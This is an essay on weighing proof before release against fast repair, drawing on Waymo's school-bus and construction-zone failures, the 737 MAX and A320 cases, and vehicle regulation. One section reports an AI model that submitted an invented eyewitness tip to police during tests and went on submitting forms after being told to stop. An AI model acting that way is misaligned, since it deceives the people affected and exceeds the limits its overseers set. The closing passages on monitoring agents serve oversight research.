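The best-documented case happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but cannot enforce them, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five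 other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hurt.

The November repair could not have prevented this, because the software had stopped the car correctly and a person then gave it the wrong answer. The violation looks the same on the bus's camera as one caused by the original fault. Engineers who counted only tickets might wrongly conclude that the November code had failed and search it for a bug. Possible repairs are better training for the workers, or a rule that one person's answer cannot release a car that has stopped for a bus.

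The cars may also have had trouble recognising the signals. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to an Austin parking lot and tested them for four hours with seven school buses. A Waymo spokesperson described this in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests the company did not think that yielding too eagerly was the only fault. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 violations by mid-January.

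### What Austin's tickets show about the repair

Pickford told The Texas Tribune that Austin had issued Waymo 25 tickets by early March 2026, six of them after the repair. The first 19 came over about 12.5 weeks, or 1.5 a week. The last six came over about 13 school weeks, excluding roughly three weeks of holidays, so the rate fell about 70%, to 0.46 a week.

If the repair had done nothing and the cars had met buses equally often in both periods, there would have been less than a 1% chance of six or fewer of the 25 tickets falling in the second period. So the improvement is almost certainly real. Its size is much less certain, because the same method shows with 95% confidence only that the rate fell by at least 30%.

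If all 12 tickets that Waymo attributed to the fault came from Austin, the other seven were issued at a rate of 0.56 a week before the repair, close to the 0.46 a week after it. We would expect this pattern if the November update completely removed the fault it targeted and did nothing about the others. Testing that explanation would require knowing the cause of each later ticket, and so far the NTSB has published a detailed account of only one.

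Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another violation in Austin on 25 March. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. By early November, that made roughly 20 school weeks without a citation, about enough to show that a rate of 1.5 a week has fallen by 90%, or by 89% after allowing for the old rate being an estimate.

Starting the count just after the last failure makes the record look better. Counting from 17 November 2025 instead gives seven violations in about 35 school weeks, or 0.2 a week, which is still 87% below the old rate. Waymo has good reason to say that its cars now behave better around school buses in Austin. The November repair can explain most of the improvement, the fall from 1.5 tickets a week to about 0.46. But the tickets stopped only after March, more than four months later, so the repair probably doesn't explain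 the rest.

### Why the regulator reopened the question

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The agency says it did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It has not published the totals.

That is hard to reconcile with Austin's tickets, most of which date from before the repair. If the regulator's list includes Austin's 19 early violations, it must also include at least 20 later incidents, only about seven of which are from Austin's tickets. The rest must have happened elsewhere or without a ticket. Waymo's first known case, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a ticket, so a lack of citations does not rule out incidents.

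Even if most of the incidents happened after the repair, the incident rate may have fallen. The period since the repair includes nearly three times as many school weeks as the period before it, and the fleet has grown by about a third, so Waymo's cars may have met nearly four times as many school buses after the repair as before it. In that case, 20 later incidents would mean a large improvement, while 75 would mean hardly any.

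Almost a year earlier, NHTSA had told Waymo to provide the missing number, the count of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, has said publicly only that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (quoted in Education Week, 2026).

The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), whereas the recall covered 3,067. The recall figure counts the cars that had the faulty software in autumn 2025. The fleet as a whole has grown, so the smaller figure is probably the number of those cars still in service. Waymo reported updating all 3,067, so the difference doesn't mean that 172 cars missed the repair.

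The number of encounters would also help settle a disagreement over whether Waymo's cars handle them better than human drivers do. Peña said the update had made the cars better than human drivers, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

Austin mailed more than 6,700 tickets in the first months of the school year, and about one in 350 was for a Waymo. Waymos were therefore as good as the average driver if they also made up one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If they made up only one in 3,500, their rate was ten times the average, as Koopman estimated. After the repair cut the rate by 70%, they would have matched the average driver at about one in 1,100. Peña's statement and Koopman's estimate could both be true, because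 Peña was describing the cars after the update and Koopman the whole record.

### Floodwater and traffic cones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away.

Waymo restricted its service on the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later, it decided to issue a recall. The filing describes the restriction as an interim remedy, and NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

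The restriction doesn't seem to have been enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its taxis were entering flooded streets. As with icy roads, a restriction works only if somebody knows beforehand where the danger will be. Restricting taxis on fast roads also doesn't keep them off flooded side streets.

The construction-zone failures began on 11 April, when a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and onto a freeway under construction. Five more cars made similar errors on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began its review the next day, nine days after the first case. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learned of planned closures and responded to them.

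On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The cause was partly different this time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or did both. Better information about planned closures would not correct the second fault.

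Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It started installing new software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June, 79 days after the first case. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, which led to California's freeway ban.

Thirteen cars entered construction zones before the repair and three afterwards, but several cars that enter closures on one night probably do so for the same reason, so it is safer to count dates. Cars entered construction zones on three dates in the roughly six months after Waymo opened its freeway service in California, and on one date in the 19 weeks after the cars returned. If the repair had achieved nothing, about 2.2 such dates would be expected in those 19 weeks, and one or none would occur about a third of the time.

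A day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement would not have applied if nothing on Interstate 280 looked like one. Waymo called these episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

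In the San Antonio flood, and often around the buses, the software detected the danger but chose wrongly between stopping and doing something else. A runtime monitor would have needed explicit rules to prevent this, such as never driving into water of unknown depth. A monitor that looked only for unfamiliar images would not have helped, and neither would a better camera.

### Keeping the cars away

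Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood and of the May construction-zone incidents, whereas new software took weeks. A restriction can work before anyone has diagnosed the fault. By keeping its cars on city streets from 19 May, Waymo could prevent them from driving between cones on freeways without knowing why they had done so. Engineers also have less to check, because a restriction keeps the car out of a situation without changing how it drives elsewhere. New code can cause problems anywhere, as the August release did.

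But a restriction protects people only while it lasts, and it works best when the danger is tied to a place, such as a freeway. School buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so Austin ISD, the school district, proposed a restriction by time. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), it demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused.

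Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars, or avoided school buses by using the apps that track them. Koopman also counts two failed fixes, and argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. Koopman adds that if the behaviour was new that autumn, the miles driven earlier were evidence about different software. Waymo's own filing supports this last point, at least for the 12 tickets the company attributed to the August release.

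The comparison with one driver's licence is less convincing, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. A reader of Koopman's post asked whether cars that do worse in a few rare situations are worth accepting if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall. Waymo's cars have so few injury crashes that taking them off the road for eight hours a day could hurt more people than it protected, if passengers switched to human drivers. The district also wanted the pause to last until Waymo could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law, but no amount of testing can provide that guarantee.

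A shorter pause would have been much easier to justify. By 30 October, Waymo knew the cause and had a repair. Keeping cars off Austin's streets during bus hours until they were repaired would have taken at most 18 days. Austin recorded five violations between 5 and 14 November alone. In one, a car drove off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo had told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the release had only begun that day.

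Waymo withdrew from freeways in every market in November 2026, although the ban it faced applied only in California. To return, it has to show the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its corrections work. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and they can count closures as well as miles. If the test cars passed 300 closures without entering any, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1% per closure. At that rate, a fleet that met 20 closures a night could still drive into one every five nights, so the department would need thousands of closures, or good evidence from simulation.

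## Deciding what must be shown before release and what can be left to repair

Before Waymo's cars return to California's freeways, officials will have to weigh counts of construction zones, simulation results and the company's explanation of what it changed. None of these is enough on its own. Developers increasingly combine such evidence in a safety case, a document that sets out what they claim about a system, why they believe it and what could prove them wrong.

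### Breaking a claim into evidence and doubts

UL 4600, a standard that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain. Koopman was its principal author. The standard lets developers choose their own claims and evidence, without setting a maximum crash rate or prescribing particular tests. But they must address every item on its long lists of hazards and pitfalls or explain why it doesn't apply.

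ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the harm a system can do when nothing in it has broken. For example, a research car stopped in a roundabout because a red truck looked like a red light. Engineers who follow the standard correct the system's behavior in the hazardous situations they know about, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company claims that its taxi illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. A safety case might divide the claim like this:

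| Part of the claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi recognises the bus and its signals | Tests with real buses in different light | The tests may leave out some bus designs |
| It stops and waits until the signals go off | Thousands of closed-loop simulations | Another rule, such as making way for priority vehicles, may override this one |
| A remote worker does not wrongly tell it to go | Workers' answers in staged cases | Workers may do worse on a busy day |
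| The company notices violations | A comparison of its own count with footage from the buses' cameras | Many buses have no cameras |

Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters. If reviewers think each of the four has a 2% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true could be as high as 8%.

The last row matters because violations the company misses weaken the road evidence. By the rule of three, supporting the claim requires 30,000 encounters without a violation. If the company notices only half of all violations, 30,000 encounters with none recorded support a limit of only one violation in 5,000 encounters.

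The table is easy to fill in after Waymo's school-bus recall. Before the recall, somebody would have had to think of a conflict between waiting for a bus and making way for one. Reviewers can't get that idea from a safety case, but they can use the safety case to find a specific place to look.

A safety case can also become a way to justify a decision people have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed serious hazards.

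### How Waymo approves a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list the twelve criteria that their employer, Waymo, uses to approve new software. Some concern whether staff have finished necessary work, such as analysing hazards, testing each requirement and tracing serious bugs. Others concern the car's predicted behaviour.

In one set of tests, another road user creates a dangerous situation, and engineers compare the car's response with a reference such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. This is a higher standard than the average drivers Waymo uses in its public comparison. Another criterion covers improper stops and stranded cars, especially near fast roads, which are largely missing from the public crash figures. Waymo also looks at how often its engineers are still discovering new rare situations that could cause severe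 injuries, which gives some indication of how many remain undiscovered.

At Waymo, specialists report on each criterion to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board decides whether to release the software and under what conditions. It can limit the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles between cities and release the software in stages. After release, a field safety team watches for new problems, and the company can suspend part or all of the service.

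Waymo gives no numerical targets, which is the weakness of its approach. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Until then, nobody outside the company can tell whether a release passed comfortably or barely. There is also no fixed formula for combining the twelve results, so the decision to release is a matter of judgment. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for release.

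The faulty school-bus release came out in August 2025, about three months after the paper. If it went through this review, the review missed the problem, even though one of the review's criteria covers traffic rules and can include success rates per encounter.

Liu and colleagues want an independent organisation to test each vehicle as a black box. It would first check basic skills, as a human driving test does, and then estimate the crash rate using importance sampling. They cite a finding that more than 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test of ordinary competence would be worthwhile. An outside test would also give regulators numbers that the company had not chosen. But the tester would need a good simulator for each vehicle, and would learn little from driving behaviour about how well a company notices and repairs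 failures.

### Where the law puts the burden

The table compares four legal systems.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| US federal car rules | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Companies report crashes and recall defective vehicles |
| UN Regulation 185 | An authority reviews the maker's safety management, safety case and tests | The maker monitors and reports performance |
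| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle to drive itself | The government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation |
| Aircraft certification | The regulator approves the design | The regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet |

American federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. States can demand more, as California does with its permits. NHTSA, the federal regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. GlobalAutoRegs lists a comment period that runs until 31 July 2027.

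The UN regulation requires more evidence before release. According to UN News, makers need an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life, and a car must drive at least as well as a competent human. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules don't set a single performance threshold. Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let makers choose how to show that they meet the human standard, as long as they explain their method. This flexibility suits a field with no agreed method, but it could make two companies' evidence very hard to compare.

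The regulation was still a draft in early December 2026. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them, at least 13, have objected. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) explains that a company could then build a car in one of these countries and sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada backed identical rules under a separate agreement that has no such mutual recognition.

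The drafters are already discussing amendments. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. It also proposed explicit steps for getting from a problem in service to a repair and a review of the approval. Britain asked how a car should perform when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. San Francisco's power cut showed why the Commission's proposals and Britain's question matter.

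Britain's Act sets a similar standard, the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. For each authorised vehicle, a company is legally responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Government inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

Aviation has strong rules both before and after release. Engineers classify each possible failure by its worst effect, and software that could cause a catastrophe must go through the strictest development checks. If a danger appears later, the regulator can ground the aircraft until airlines have dealt with it.

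### What fast repair can achieve

Suppose a failure mode occurs at random $r$ times per mile, the fleet drives $m$ miles a week, and the repair window is $T$ weeks. The expected number of failures up to the repair is

$$F = 1 + rmT.$$

The 1 is the failure that reveals the problem, and $rmT$ is the average number that follow while engineers work on it. If the problem causes one failure per 10 million miles and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, close to Waymo's recent mileage, there will be an average of 1.4 failures if the repair takes one week and 11.4 if it takes 26 weeks.

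Reducing the window from 26 weeks to one therefore prevents ten failures on average, but even reducing it to zero would not prevent the first failure. Relying on repair is sensible if that failure is a scraped bumper, but not if it kills a busload of people.

The formula assumes that somebody notices the first failure and that the repair works. If people notice each failure with probability $d$, there will be $1/d$ failures on average up to and including the one they notice. If each repair works with probability $s$, and engineers learn that one hasn't worked only when they notice another failure, the whole cycle happens $1/s$ times on average. The expected number becomes

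$$F = \frac{1/d + rmT}{s}.$$

With a one-week window, a 25% chance of noticing each failure and a 50% chance that a repair works, there are 8.8 failures instead of 1.4. Instant repairs would only reduce the number to eight, while noticing every failure would reduce it to 2.8.

Repair speed also matters little for very rare failure modes. At one failure per 10 billion miles, a 26-week repair window results in only 1.01 expected failures, including the one that reveals the problem, so that first failure causes almost all the harm. If the system has a heavy tail of such failure modes, repairing each one quickly hardly reduces the total harm.

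An operator that can stop the fleet can prevent further failures before the repair is ready. If it can keep every car out of the dangerous situation within a day, the effective window is one day, and the common failure mode causes only 1.06 failures on average, even if the new software takes six months.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, and repeatedly pushed the nose down. America's Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to change the software. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft,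 and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a software fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. This was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft at once than it sounds, because the estimate covered up to 45 years and an eventual fleet of roughly 4,800 aircraft. It implied about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years or fewer. Around 300 aircraft flew during the 19 weeks between the two crashes, for a total of about 110 aircraft-years. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%.

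The fleet's record suggested a much higher crash rate. By a rough count from Boeing's deliveries, the fleet had flown only about 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. One crash in 150 aircraft-years implies about a 50% chance of another in the next 110 aircraft-years. That is probably too high, because a rate based on the crash that prompted the repair tends to be exaggerated. But if the true rate had been one crash in 10,000 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash so early would have been only about 1.5%.

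The FAA was relying on the instructions to pilots as an interim repair, and the lower figure was defensible only if those instructions had removed most of the danger. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that investigated the crashes, said the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly.

If a crash would kill all of the roughly 170 people on board, a 1% chance of one during the repair window means 1.7 expected deaths, and a 50% chance means 85. When a failure is this severe and its rate this uncertain, it is sensible to stop the fleet before refining the estimate.

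The MAX also shows the risk of relying on approval before release. It had passed one of the world's most demanding certification systems. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and counter it within seconds, but neither crew did.

### The Airbus A320 rollback

Regulators acted after a single A320 incident in October 2025. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) describes the worst case as a movement of the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, that could overstress the aircraft's structure. Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified the computer only as a possible contributing factor, but EASA ordered airlines to restore the earlier software immediately. The aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

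The low cost of the repair made it easier to act on incomplete evidence. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the American order covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. Labour for those 550 was estimated at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 in total, not counting parts.

Most of the repair window came before regulators ordered airlines not to fly unrepaired aircraft with passengers, so finding the cause two weeks earlier would have cut passengers' exposure by nearly half. Restoring the software in one day instead of three would have made little difference, because the order was already in place by then.

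The rollback was possible because an earlier version with a long service record was available. Boeing had no equivalent for the MAX, which had used MCAS since it entered service.

### A false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form with an invented account of seeing someone who matched "the description", but according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect.

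The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that after discovering the tip, Anthropic ended the automated test and added another validation step for future ones. So for nearly all of the time in which the failure could have been repaired, nobody had noticed it.

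People usually notice a car crash, but a submitted form looks like any other. Software agents do leave a complete record, though, and Anthropic later used the transcript to work out what had happened. A simple runtime monitor that flagged every form submission for a person to check could have revealed the problem the same day.

Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. A rule against submitting forms might not have been enough. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, and it still submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

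The company also built tools to detect and block unsafe actions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the tools blocked every case the company had found. Like replaying a crash, this is only the first check, because the tools also need to work on websites and forms outside those cases.

The tip did little harm because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. That protection was outside Anthropic's control. If detectives had received the tip, they might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person.

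### The case for more proof first

People who want more proof before release can argue that the first failure harms someone, such as a pedestrian, who never agreed to let a taxi company learn from its mistakes. A fleet also poses a risk that human drivers don't, because a software update can give every car the same fault overnight.

Repair is also less dependable than it looks. Waymo's school-bus violations continued for months after its repair. Companies have to notice a failure, understand it and admit it, and they may have commercial reasons to be slow at each step. It is also much harder for a regulator to stop a service that thousands of people rely on than to withhold permission before release.

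A severe failure can also destroy the benefits that early release was supposed to bring. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later. More caution might have kept a second large American company in the market.

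### The case for releasing sooner

The main argument for releasing sooner is that human drivers keep killing people during the delay. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's record implies that its cars have about 0.8 fewer crashes a week involving serious injury or death than human drivers would. If Waymo had taken its fleet off the road for a year to look for more faults, and people had driven the same miles, there would have been about 42 more of these crashes.

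This calculation overstates the benefit of early release, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. It also relies on a record that nobody had when the service began. For a completely new system, the benefit is a guess and may be negative.

In a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves simulated hundreds of possible futures and found that introducing self-driving cars when they are just 10% safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. In some of these futures, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. The result depends partly on cars improving as they gain experience on the road, so that releasing them earlier leads to better cars sooner. Acting on it also requires knowing that the cars are 10% safer, which would take billions of miles of driving to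 show from deaths alone.

Longer testing also has diminishing returns, because some causes of failure appear only in service. Another month of ordinary test flights would probably not have revealed the A320's weakness.

### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a delay of $D$ weeks gives engineers a probability $q$ of finding and removing a particular failure mode. Each failure would do an amount of harm $S$, and the new system would prevent an amount of harm $B$ every week. Waiting is then worthwhile if

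$$q\,S\,F > B\,D.$$

For the taxis, measure harm in serious crashes, so $B$ is 0.8. A ten-week delay to the whole service costs 8. If the failure mode occurs once per 10 million miles, each failure is one serious crash, and the engineers have a 50% chance of finding it, the delay prevents 0.7 crashes with a one-week repair window and 5.7 with a 26-week window. Releasing is better in both cases. If each failure is as bad as ten serious crashes, the delay prevents the equivalent of 7 or 57, so releasing is only slightly better with fast repair, and much worse with slow repair. (With many failure modes, the engineers should add up the left-hand side for all of them.)

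The answer is very different for an update to a service that is already running, because the old software can keep driving while engineers test the new version. The benefit of releasing the update is only its improvement over the old version. Waymo's cars have about 0.04 serious crashes a week, so even if an update would prevent all of them, delaying it by ten weeks would allow only about 0.4 serious crashes. Preventing deaths caused by human drivers is a good reason to start a taxi service, but a poor reason to rush a routine update. An update that repairs a known danger is an exception.

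The harm, $S$, depends on how severe a failure is and whether people can reverse it. An online shop can usually recover a mistaken refund, and police can discard a false tip if they learn soon enough that it is false. Such failures can be left to repair if somebody notices them in time. A death or a leaked password database can't be reversed, so more must be shown before release.

Releasing new software to a small part of the fleet limits the harm a fault can do before it is repaired, but it also delays discovery. If only 1% of the fleet has the new software, a failure that occurs once per 10 million miles will take almost five years on average to appear. A small release therefore protects people mainly from common faults. Rarer faults will emerge after the release expands, so the company needs to be as ready to stop the fleet then as in the first week.

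Stopping the system must also be safe. An airline can leave an aircraft on the ground, but something must take over from a power-grid controller the moment it switches off, and thousands of driverless taxis that stop where they are can block a city's streets. Developers who want to rely on fast repair should have to show before release that they can safely stop or restrict the whole fleet. A timed exercise in doing this would be good evidence, and far easier to obtain than a billion miles of driving.

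Developers should also show that they would notice a failure. For a software agent, this could mean adding 20 improper actions to its records without telling the people who monitor it. If the monitors find 19 within a day, fast repair is at least possible. If they have found only five after two months, the developers should limit the agent to actions that people approve first.
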